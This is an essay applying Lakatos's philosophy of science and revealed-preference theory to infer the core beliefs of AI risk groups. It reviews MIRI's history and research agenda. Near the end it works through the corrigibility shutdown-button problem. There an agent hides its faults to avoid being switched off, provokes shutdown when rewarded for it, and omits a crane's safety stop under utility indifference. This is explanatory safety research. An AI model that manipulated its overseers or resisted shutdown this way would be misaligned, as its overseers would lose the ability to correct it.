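# What the Work and Policies of AI Risk Groups Show About Their Core Beliefs

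## Hard cores, and why conduct is evidence of them

AI risk groups are organisations that do research or campaign because they think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The general worry is that such a system might well act as an agent, choosing actions to bring about outcomes. If it worked towards outcomes that nobody had intended, people might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and current methods for it are imperfect.

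Groups that share this worry have chosen very different work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gave up mathematical theory to campaign for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a Californian non-profit, tries to explain what neural networks, the trained mathematical systems behind modern AI, compute. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is building a system meant to predict and explain without having goals of its own.

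Some of this variety must come from skill, money and taste, but some may come from differences of belief that are hard to find in the groups' published arguments. One way to look for those differences is to ask what each group refuses to reconsider. Philosophers of science discuss this question in terms that come mostly from Imre Lakatos.

### How a research programme works

Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, set out his account in 1970, in a long essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Good scientists often keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. Lakatos was criticizing a simple reading of Karl Popper, on which scientists propose a bold theory, test it, and drop it once a prediction fails. If the earth circles the sun, for example, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over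 a year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts, nobody detected that shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus, and by then astronomers had long regarded the moving earth as an established fact.

Lakatos made the point with an invented physicist who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist supposes that an unknown second planet is pulling it off course. He works out the second planet's mass and orbit and asks an astronomer to look for it. It is too small to see with any existing telescope, so the astronomer spends three years getting a bigger one, but still doesn't find it. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust may be hiding the planet, and has a satellite sent up to find the cloud. When the satellite doesn't find one, he suggests that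 a magnetic field may have disturbed its instruments. He never counts any of these failures against Newton's laws.

Each of these moves is logically permissible. Let C stand for Newton's laws, A for everything else the physicist must assume to get a prediction, and O for the predicted path. If C and A are both true, O follows. O turns out to be wrong, so at least one of C and A is false. Logic doesn't determine which, so the physicist has to choose which to reject.

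A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share a hard core, the set of claims that members agree not to give up when predictions fail. For Newtonians, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Members instead change a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as how many bodies there are, how heavy they are, and how a telescope bends light. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule against directing refutations at the core. Its positive heuristic is a plan for which problems to take up, in what order, and by what means.

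The real case behind the story is Uranus, whose observed orbit differed from the calculated one. The textbook *What is this thing called Science?*, by Chalmers, sorts the responses open to a Newtonian. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed an undiscovered planet, a change to the belt that an observer could check, and Johann Galle found Neptune in 1846. A Newtonian could instead have blamed a new kind of distortion in telescopes, provided he also offered a way to test for it. Calling the odd path the "natural motion" of Uranus would have been unacceptable because it leads to no new test. On Lakatos's account, anyone who said that the sun attracts Uranus by something other than the inverse-square law would have left the Newtonian programme.

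The same habit was less successful with Mercury, whose orbit also drifts in a way that Newton's laws do not predict. Astronomers found no unseen body there but kept Newton's laws for decades anyway, until Einstein's theory came along, and Lakatos thought they were right to. But he also wrote that if a programme stops anticipating new facts, its members might have to abandon the core. He called a programme progressive while its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned on schedule. He called it degenerating when its members only explain away what has already gone wrong, which was his verdict on Marxism. Lakatos thought every serious programme has a hard core, so saying that a group has one is not an accusation of dogmatism.

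### The core as a decision

A claim belongs to the hard core because of how its adherents treat it, not because of its content. Newton's law of gravitation is a statement about masses and distances, and an outsider could treat it as open to refutation. For Newtonians it was, in Lakatos's phrase, "'irrefutable' by the methodological decision of its protagonists". When a calculation failed, they checked the telescope, proposed an undiscovered planet or redid the sums, but they kept the law.

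This is why people's conduct bears on what is in their hard core at least as much as their stated beliefs do. A Newtonian might sincerely say that the law of gravitation was open to revision. But if she blamed something else after each of twenty failed predictions, the law was still part of her hard core.

The positive heuristic gives a further reason to look at the work. Lakatos held that scientists in a strong programme decide the order of their problems in advance, largely without regard to the known anomalies. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. That model broke his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. Next he took several planets attracted by the sun but not by each other, then planets with some size, then spinning and wobbling ones, and then the planets' pulls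 on one another. He began to look more anxiously at the facts only at about this point. The earlier steps came from an idea of what planets are, which Lakatos put as "gravitating spinning-tops of roughly spherical shape", rather than from any failed prediction. Someone who had only Newton's list of problems, in order, could have worked out a good deal of what he took for granted.

Lakatos noted in a footnote the philosopher John Watkins's point that a person may reject a doctrine as a statement of fact and still follow the prescriptions that go with it. A physicist might doubt that the universe is a clockwork but keep looking for mechanical explanations because doing so has worked. Conduct is therefore good evidence of the rules people work by but weaker evidence of what they believe.

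Chalmers has a more basic doubt about whether the decisions ever took place. Lakatos gives no real evidence that Newtonians made such decisions, and Chalmers finds it unclear what kind of study would supply it. That is a fair complaint about a scattered community of astronomers over two centuries, but it has less force against an organisation with a director and paid staff, which has to decide what to fund and what to close down, and often publishes its reasons.

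### Newtonians who would have changed Newton's law

Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, challenged the Newtonian example in 1976. In *Imre Lakatos*, Allan (2016) reports and endorses his objection that, historically, not every member of a programme has decided to treat its core as irrefutable, since some Newtonians suggested changes to the mathematical form of the law of gravitation.

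*The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann, 2010) describes a well-documented episode of this kind. The points where the Moon is nearest to and farthest from the earth travel round the earth about once every nine years, but the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut repeatedly calculated eighteen years from Newton's inverse-square law. In November 1747 he told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the law needed correcting, and proposed adding a 1/r³ term to Newton's 1/r². The new term would make a large difference at the Moon's distance from the earth and almost none at the sun's. Leonhard Euler agreed that Newton's law seemed to fail for the Moon, but he rejected Clairaut's replacement, which would have given wrong results for Mercury.

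Others behaved more as Lakatos would have expected. Jean le Rond d'Alembert kept the law and proposed an additional magnetic force to account for the Moon's motion. The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse square as sacred on metaphysical grounds, but contributed nothing to the mathematics. In May 1749 Clairaut retracted, having found that some small terms he had neglected in his approximation mattered. With those terms included, Newton's law accounted for the Moon's motion.

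Such doubts continued. In the 1840s the British astronomer George Biddell Airy believed that Newton's law might not hold at great distances, and that this might explain Uranus's orbit, according to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*. Chalmers adds that some in the nineteenth century seriously tried to account for Mercury's orbit by modifying the inverse-square law.

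A defender of Lakatos could reply that Clairaut left the programme in 1747 and rejoined it in 1749. This fits the definitions, but if challenging the core is enough to end a person's membership, no history could ever show a member challenging it. A better reply is that, as Lakatos remarked, a core develops slowly, by trial and error. Sixty years after Newton's *Principia* the law may not yet have hardened, and Clairaut's failure to improve on it may have been part of the hardening. This doesn't explain the case of Airy, a century later. Lakatos also advised historians to write an idealised, rational version of events first and only then compare it with what happened, so a few exceptions would not have troubled him much. But his scheme then describes how a programme ought to run, and leaves open how closely any actual programme follows it.

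Allan accepts most of the scheme, but he drops the idea that people protect a core by decision and tries to keep the idea that cores are stable. He suggests that Newtonians held on to the inverse-square law because they partly understood it. Anything that spreads evenly from a point, as light and radiant heat do, thins out over a sphere whose area grows as r², so its intensity falls as 1/r². Gravity fitted the same geometry, and magnetic and electrical attraction later turned out to fit it too. Changing the law for gravity alone would have made a partly understood force unexplained. On this view, people keep a core because they would lose too much explanation by giving it up, and they might give it up if they would lose less.

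Allan's reply seems the most plausible, and accepting it means conceding a good deal to Musgrave, because hardness becomes a matter of degree. A loyal member may propose revising the central claim when nothing else works, as Clairaut did before withdrawing his proposal two years later. A claim may also go unchanged because the case for it is good, so an outsider who sees only what people keep and what they change will find it hard to tell stubbornness from sound judgement.

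### Stated core and revealed core

A group's stated core is what it says is essential to its case that AI is dangerous. Its revealed core is what its chosen work and policies show it treats as fixed. Suppose a group says its case depends on fast AI progress, but progress slows for ten years and the group continues the same projects under the same plan. Speed was part of its stated core, but the assumptions its projects still need in order to make sense are better candidates for its revealed core.

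What people say they believe can differ from what they actually believe without anybody lying. People leave out what seems too obvious to argue for, put forward what they expect to persuade, and have reputations to protect. D'Alembert, a chief editor of the French encyclopedia, assured its readers that the Newtonian system would come out of the Moon affair honourably, and announced that he would soon publish on the subject. Bodenmann shows that he had no solution at the time.

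MIRI, ARC and LawZero need not have hard cores. Lakatos drew his main examples from long-lived programmes in physics and chemistry, whose members shared laws and measurements. A small organisation may hold all its views tentatively, assigning a rough probability to each, or it may employ people who disagree about fundamentals but like the same method. MIRI has said that it wants no fixed beliefs.

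Lakatos's scheme also may not apply well outside physics. Chalmers, like Paul Feyerabend before him, complains that Lakatos assumed without argument that other fields must resemble physics. Chalmers points out that people in markets respond to economists' theories, while planets do not respond to astronomers' theories. This difference matters for AI because a group that predicts an AI disaster hopes that developers and governments will hear the prediction and prevent the disaster. If no disaster comes, neither the group nor its critics can easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or whether people acted on it. Clear failures of prediction, which Lakatos's account depends on, will therefore be scarce in this field, but changes in what a group works on are easier to find and date.

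Lakatos admitted that even in physics one can reconstruct a programme's core only with hindsight. Allan, following Feyerabend, adds that without reasonably clear rules a historian can pick whatever material suits the story, but he offers no such rules. It would be even easier to find whatever core one was looking for in these organisations, because they are so young and some have already changed course.

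## What can be inferred from the work a group chooses

Economists have long faced a similar difficulty in working out what people want from what they buy. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility, a measure of how much a person values things, from economic theory. Nobody seemed able to measure it, so he wanted to base the theory of demand on observed choices alone, an approach now known as revealed preference. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), this did not go as he had planned. Houthakker showed in 1950 that choices meeting certain consistency conditions always correspond to some utility function, and Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct one from a finite set of choices. These results gave economists who had wanted to do without utility the tools to calculate it.

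The standard objection to revealed preference is that people's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, having mistaken it for avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would wrongly expect him to choose it again. Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, quotes another example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Juliet is only drugged, and Romeo could still elope with her, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to life with her. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs.

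An AI risk group's beliefs are more often unknown than its values, and inferring those beliefs from its work requires knowing something about what it values.

### Why one choice fits many beliefs

Let s be a possible state of the world, P(s) the probability a group assigns to s, and U(a,s) the value to the group of doing act a if s is true. In the usual model, the group picks the act a that maximizes the sum of P(s)U(a,s) over all states.

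A group's choice to work on AI safety does not by itself show how likely the group thinks the danger is, because the choice also depends on how much the group would value the work if the danger were real. Suppose safety research is worth 10 units to a group if superintelligence is dangerous and nothing if it isn't, while some other charitable work is worth 4 units either way. If the group thinks the danger is 50% likely, it expects 5 units from safety research and chooses that. A second group thinks the danger is only 1% likely, but cares so much about future generations that safety research would be worth 500 units to it if the danger were real. It also expects 5 units from safety research, so it makes the same choice.

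This can be done with any choice. If P′ is any other set of probabilities that gives some chance to every state P does, and U′(a,s) = P(s)U(a,s)/P′(s), then P′(s)U′(a,s) equals P(s)U(a,s) for every act in every state. Somebody with P′ and U′ would therefore rank all possible acts exactly as somebody with P and U does, so observing more choices can't show which pair a person has. Dreze (2015) notes in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences* that only the products of probability and utility matter to decisions. Zambrano goes further in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, concluding that if an observer knows nothing about a person's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions could be the choice of somebody maximising utility.

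Observers know something about how AI risk groups value different outcomes. These groups say human extinction would be terrible, and there is little reason to doubt them. But they may differ in how much they care about people not yet born, or about the good AI could do if it came sooner, and an outsider could easily mistake either difference in values for a difference in beliefs.

### Comparing two candidate cores

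A more manageable question is how far a piece of work, W, should move an observer between two possible hard cores, C and C′. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on C against C′ after seeing W are the odds beforehand multiplied by P(W|C)/P(W|C′), the probability of the work if C is the core divided by its probability if C′ is.

Suppose a group's core belief is either C, that no current method could align a superintelligence, or C′, that current methods would do so with enough effort. The group publishes tests that catch AI models deceiving their users. It might do this to warn the public if it holds C, or to improve its methods if it holds C′. If 30% of groups that hold C would publish such tests, and 20% of groups that hold C′ would, the ratio is 1.5, and an observer who began at even odds should move only to 60% in favour of C. Now suppose the group instead turns down a large grant to improve current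 methods, which 20% of groups that hold C would do but only 2% of those that hold C′. The ratio is then 10, and an observer who began at even odds should move to about 91%.

Nobody has such percentages for real groups, but thinking in this way guards against the common mistake of noticing that a group's work fits a belief and stopping there. The work may fit the rival belief just as well. A reader commenting at Human Progress asks a version of the right question about people who warn of extinction from AI: if they mainly wanted status, funding and influence, what would they do differently? The commenter thinks they would still make catastrophic predictions and demand global governance. If so, those activities are poor evidence of either sincere fear or a desire for status.

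Several pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, because an observer can multiply their likelihood ratios. But this is valid only if each piece would still be informative once the others were known. Three projects that one director approved in the same week for the same reason should count as little more than one project.

### Working on an idea without believing it

*Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 2023) recounts that for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists spent time and money developing Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. Edward Frankland, for example, used the theory but did not want anyone to think he was a blind believer in it.

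In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Scientists who accept a theory judge that it has solved its problems well so far. Scientists who pursue a theory work on developing it, which Laudan thought was justified if it had been solving problems faster than its rivals. A young theory may therefore be worth pursuing even if it has too few successes to accept, and scientists may have good reason to accept an old theory with many successes without doing much more work on it.

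Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in astronomy, geology and genetics that scientists who join rival programmes often disagree about which theory will be best later, or about which questions and data matter most. Outsiders often misread this as disagreement about which theory is best now. ARC and LawZero could in principle agree about every danger from AI and still do different work, because ARC thinks it most important to explain existing networks and LawZero thinks it most important to design a safer kind of system.

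The distinction between belief and pursuit doesn't explain why a scientist who wants true beliefs would work on a theory she thinks is probably false. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that this makes sense once she considers what other scientists are doing. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule, and who can either use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all use X-rays because they agree that method is more likely to work, and they still haven't found the structure.

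Kitcher's model can be applied to a field of 100 researchers and two methods for making superintelligence safe. With n researchers working on it, method A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)), and method B with probability 0.1(1 − e^(−n/20)). Each additional researcher adds less than the one before, and A's chance always stays below 60% and B's below 10%. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities.

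Suppose 90 people are working on A and 10 on B. One more researcher would add about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success by joining A and about 0.30 by joining B, nine times as much. A is the better method, but 90 people have already done most of what can be done with it. The split is best when one more researcher would add the same amount to either method, so 0.6e^(−n/20) = 0.1e^(−(100−n)/20), where n is the number working on A. This gives n = 50 + 10 ln 6, or about 68.

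| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 90 | 10 | 63.3% |
| 68 | 32 | 66.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 64.3% |

So about a third of the field, 32 people, should work on method B, even though everyone, including those 32, thinks it is only one-sixth as likely to succeed as the alternative. An outsider who inferred from their work that they think B is more likely to succeed would be wrong about all of them.

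The result depends on the shape of the curves. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few researchers achieve almost nothing. If the better method is of this kind and could make good use of the whole field, everybody should work on it. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that the model also requires every researcher to know what all the others are doing. This assumption is less far-fetched in a field as small as AI risk than in chemistry, but it is still an idealisation.

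Kitcher thought researchers could divide themselves sensibly among methods without being public-spirited. A scientist who wants a prize will avoid a crowded method because the competition lowers her chance of winning. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar idea to explain why scientists give all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He treats that custom as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits most.

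With the numbers above, though, the desire for a prize wouldn't lead anyone to choose B. Suppose everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of the prize. If all 100 researchers are on A, each has a 0.60% chance of winning, while someone who switched to B alone would have only a 0.49% chance. In such a field, the people on B are probably there for some other reason. They may care about the field's overall chances, have an unusual talent for B, or rate B more highly than their colleagues do. Only the last of these is a difference of belief about the method. A group can help by saying which reason applies, as ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, has done for his own choice of work.

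### Other reasons for choosing the work

Kitcher mentions talent, the difficulty of retraining, and personal and political loyalties as further influences on what scientists do, and Weisberg mentions grants and prestige. All of these make it harder to infer belief from work. For example, a team of mathematicians will probably do mathematics whatever it thinks about AI, so the probability of the work is high under either core and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

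If the main funders in a field want to pay for tests of AI models, groups with quite different beliefs will all be running those tests. Under American law, charities can lose their tax exemption if they lobby more than a limited amount, and they may not campaign for a candidate at all. So a charity that does little lobbying may still think that legislation is the only hope.

A group that fears its results could help companies build more capable AI may keep them to itself, so outsiders see only some of its work, perhaps the least revealing part. A group that wants professors or ministers to take it seriously may also choose a respectable problem over the one it thinks most urgent. This is harder for outsiders to allow for, because the group has good reason not to say so.

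A group's work may not show what most of its members believe. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. Marks said he was not speaking for Anthropic. If he is right, what such a company builds is poor evidence of what its staff believe about the danger. In a small non-profit, the work of forty people may be evidence of only one person's opinion, as with the laboratory directors Kitcher imagines, who take all their graduate students with them when they change methods.

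### "If they really believed it"

Critics often argue from the conduct of people in AI risk groups that they don't really believe their own claims. These critics say that people who truly thought AI was about to kill everyone would do something drastic, or at least stop paying into their pensions, but that people in these groups live much like their neighbours. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the critic internetofbugs sets out the argument that AI will cause extinction, step by step, up to the demand to make superintelligence illegal, and remarks that the people making it "wisely stop here" and avoid what it implies.

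The usual reply about drastic action is that believing in a danger gives people a reason to do only what would reduce it. A private attack on an AI company would be unlikely to reduce the danger, because other companies, in more than one country, would continue the same work, and the attack would discredit everyone calling for a halt. Most people also think that murder is wrong whatever it might achieve, and they still think so when they become afraid of AI. Almost everybody is peaceful, whether or not they believe in extinction, so a person's peacefulness is almost no evidence of whether they hold that belief.

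Critics also disagree about how much a group would have to do to show that it is sincere. The commenter at Human Progress condemns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for proposing that nations be willing to bomb data centres, and thinks the proposal should have ended his career. It is hard to see what would satisfy critics if people who warn of extinction are considered insincere when they propose moderate measures and dangerous when they propose extreme ones.

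The argument about saving is better, because saving is an ordinary decision people make for themselves. But a moderate fear of AI shouldn't change that decision much. A thousand dollars invested for thirty years at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $4,300. If the saver thinks there is a 30% chance that she will be dead by then or that money will no longer matter, the expected amount is still about $3,000. If she puts that chance at 90%, the expected amount falls to about $430, and she would do better to spend the money now. So the argument has some force against a person who says extinction within thirty years is nearly certain and still pays as much as possible into a pension, but little against anyone who puts the risk at 10% or 30%.

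Some people worried about AI do save less for retirement, but their reasons vary. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI write, is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told Marketplace in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was not putting money into his retirement account. He thought a catastrophe fairly likely in the longer run and wanted to be able to get at the money to live through it.

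*Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that Elon Musk, by contrast, has said that saving for retirement will be "irrelevant" because he expects AI to end scarcity. Not saving for retirement is therefore consistent with expecting extinction, turmoil, or unprecedented wealth.

A full pension account is no easier to interpret, because its owner may have changed other plans in response to AI. A commenter in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, another forum discussion, now expected powerful AI about twenty years sooner and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. This person was still saving for retirement, but was also spending more freely, giving only to charities that reduce the risk of extinction, and changing career to work on AI.

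A person who is sure of extinction gains nothing by winning a bet on it, as critics sometimes suggest believers should try to do, because she won't be alive to use the money. Baccelli (2015) analyses the general problem in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* He imagines an expert who thinks a certain candidate will win an election, but regards that result as such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won if it happened. Anyone who tried to infer the likely winner from her bets would get it wrong.

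In another of Baccelli's cases, a surgeon, Mr Smith, bets on an operation that will either cure his wife or kill her. If she dies, he will give up all worldly concerns and prefer less money to more. Baccelli assumes that Mr Smith thinks she has a one in three chance of dying. But anyone who inferred his beliefs from his bets in the standard way would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on choices alone. An observer also needs to know what people would prefer in situations they will never face, and usually has to ask them.

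A personal sacrifice can show that somebody is sincere without showing which theory of the danger they hold. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could end humanity. Fortune (2026) faulted him for not telling ordinary people what to do, since his main appeal was to other AI researchers. Giving up such a job is good evidence of real alarm. But a person might resign because he thinks alignment is impossible, because he thinks it possible but slow, or because he distrusts the people in charge. A resignation is consistent with each of these beliefs, even though they lead to different research programmes.

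### The four questions

Most work doesn't show what a group believes, because skills, money and reputation push the group towards the same work whatever its beliefs. When a group acts against these pressures, belief becomes a better explanation of what it does. Four questions help to identify such actions, or to find out what a group would do in situations that have not yet come up.

If a group has only ever had one project, an observer can't tell its core from its belt, because all its assumptions arrived together. If it drops that project for a very different one, the assumptions that only the old project needed must have been in the belt. Those it keeps are candidates for the core, though some will survive merely because nobody has reconsidered them or because the evidence for them is good. A belief's survival is most informative when the change put it under pressure. If MIRI's staff still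 hold a belief after giving up the mathematics they once thought it called for, that is a stronger sign that the belief is core than if the change had never touched it.

*What must be true for the work to make sense?* An observer can test a claim by supposing it is false and asking whether anyone would still have reason to do the work. A person who spends years on tests for deceptive AI may believe almost anything about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but must think that somebody will act on the results. An observer who looks for the assumptions that every sensible reason for a project shares doesn't have to guess which reason the group had. The example of the two methods shows the limits of this test. The 32 people on method B must think that it has some chance of working and that too few people work on it, but they don't need to think that it will probably work.

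The offers a group refuses can be good evidence of its beliefs, because groups usually have several reasons to accept money, staff, publicity or a partnership with a famous company. If a group that needs money turns down a grant because of the conditions attached, ambition and convenience are unlikely explanations, and conviction becomes much more probable. This is why the imaginary refusal above had a ratio of 10 and the published tests only 1.5. But a group may also refuse an offer because it has no time, because its lawyers object, or because it wants its supporters to see it refuse.

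Asking what result would make a group stop a project comes closest to Lakatos's own definition of a hard core. If the group says in advance that a certain result would end the project, it is treating the assumption behind that project as part of the protective belt. If it cannot describe any result that would make it reconsider a claim, that claim is probably in the core. The answer can also cover choices that the group has not yet had to make, which Baccelli found that bets alone could not do. However, a group may name a result that it never expects to see, or see the result and find a reason to carry on, so the answer is most useful when the result has already come in and an observer can check what the group did next.

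## MIRI's mathematical research and what it took for granted

MIRI gave up its first core belief within about three years of its founding. According to Longterm Wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins set it up in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky saw little danger in this because he thought an AI that intelligent would also work out what was right. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, counts that idea among the confusions common in 1998 (Soares, 2018). He writes that even people who are now serious thinkers about AI risk talked nonsense about it then.

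In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002. He looked again at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they meant anything, they would have been fatal. Although no experiment had gone wrong, he decided to stop until he knew positively that continuing was safe.

By his own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky had accepted some time earlier that somebody had to make AI friendly, but he carried on as before because he could hardly imagine failing. His conduct during that period was a better guide to what he thought than his stated belief. The institute began working on the danger once he gave up the old belief. So a founder can abandon a core belief because he has thought harder about it, and MIRI's later beliefs may be less fixed than they look.

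### The turn to mathematics

For most of the next ten years the institute's staff worked on strategy, community-building and teaching people to reason better. In 2013, soon after giving the organisation its present name, they cut back on public outreach and turned to mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2014) published a conversation from October 2013 in which its leaders explained their strategy to three critics. Yudkowsky said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He wanted to gather people who could map all the theoretical problems in the way, and to raise the money to pay them.

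Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director at the time, supported the same work for a wider mix of reasons. He too thought nobody else would do it. He also found that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did and that academics took them more seriously. By then, other groups had also taken over much of MIRI's earlier work. MIRI's choice of mathematics therefore reflects Yudkowsky's thinking about AI fairly well, but Muehlhauser's much less.

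The critics doubted that safety had to be there from the start. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later engineers could add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked why an AI should be dangerous just because nobody fully understood its vision system. Yudkowsky said he would be happy to use such a vision system, but he was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a whole system that someone had built without regard for it.

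He also distrusted testing, because a plan that works 10,000 times in simulation may still fail the first time in the real world, which is not another draw from the same distribution. If the system can also rewrite its own code, one mistake may permanently change what it is trying to do. Steinhardt replied that a system which blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not function well enough to be a threat.

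### The agent foundations agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research programme. Soares and Fallenstein argued that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligent agent would by default compete with people for resources and resist attempts to correct it. They wanted a formal account of the problem such an agent should solve before anyone built one.

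Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board never determines the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that without the idea of it, a programmer could hardly justify trusting any practical shortcut. They wanted to develop the same kind of in-principle description for general intelligence.

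One problem MIRI studied was logical uncertainty. Suppose someone knows exactly how a complicated machine works but can't figure out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the mechanism also knows all its consequences, so it gives this person no way to decide how confident to be. Real reasoners are in this position whenever they think through a plan. MIRI's researchers later made progress with logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved. Soares did not expect engineers to use it, but he was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such method.

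The agenda also included the question of what makes a decision good. In one example, an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under standard causal reasoning, each agent treats the other's move as fixed, so it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each. But identical programs make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes were 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating would have been better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounted for such logical connections, even when the other player is an imperfect copy that behaves the same way 98% of the time.

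A further problem was how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor. The agent can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because that would require it to be just as intelligent. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor's must be too, because the successor reasons the same way. In formal logic, this argument fails because of a theorem by Martin Löb. If a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that could prove that conditional for every X could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods.

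The agenda also covered how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it could learn human values, and how to build agents that let people correct them, a property Soares and Fallenstein called corrigibility.

### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a very simple form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a small model of the difficulty and did not expect anyone to fit their solution to a real machine. Their agent maximises expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. It acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and it acts again. It should shut down if they press the button, but should not prevent or cause the press. It should also make sure that any machines it builds obey the button, and otherwise do its job.

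Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers are 50% likely to press the button. If they press it, the agent gets a fixed reward, c, for shutting down. The agent can leave the programmers alone, or it can manipulate them. It can lower the chance of a press to 10% by hiding its faults, or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either manipulation takes effort, which reduces the value of the finished job to 9. The table shows the agent's expected utility for each choice.

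| Reward for shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Hide faults to prevent the press | Alarm people to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With no reward, the agent hides its faults. With a reward of 20, it misbehaves so that somebody will switch it off. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. The right reward can also change. If luck makes the finished job worth 30, a reward of 10 is much too small, and the agent goes back to hiding its faults. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on anything special about buttons.

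Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, had suggested a way to keep the reward right automatically, called utility indifference. Let U_N be the agent's score for its normal work and U_S its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S + f(a), where a is its first act and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

This gives the agent whatever score it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts whatever it expects to get for shutting down. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9, so the agent will not accept a lower score to change the chance of a press. If the programmers press the button, the agent still shuts down, because its first action has already fixed the value of f and it can now raise its score only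 through U_S.

But the same compensation makes the agent careless about what it builds. Suppose it is writing software for a crane. Adding code that stops the crane when someone presses the button takes a little time, so the finished job is worth 9.9 instead of 10. After a press, U_S is −1,000 if the crane keeps swinging and 0 if it stops. For the crane that keeps swinging, f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent's total after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. For the crane that stops, f is 9.9 and the total is 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. The agent therefore leaves out the stopping code, and would do so however bad the accident and however small the saving.

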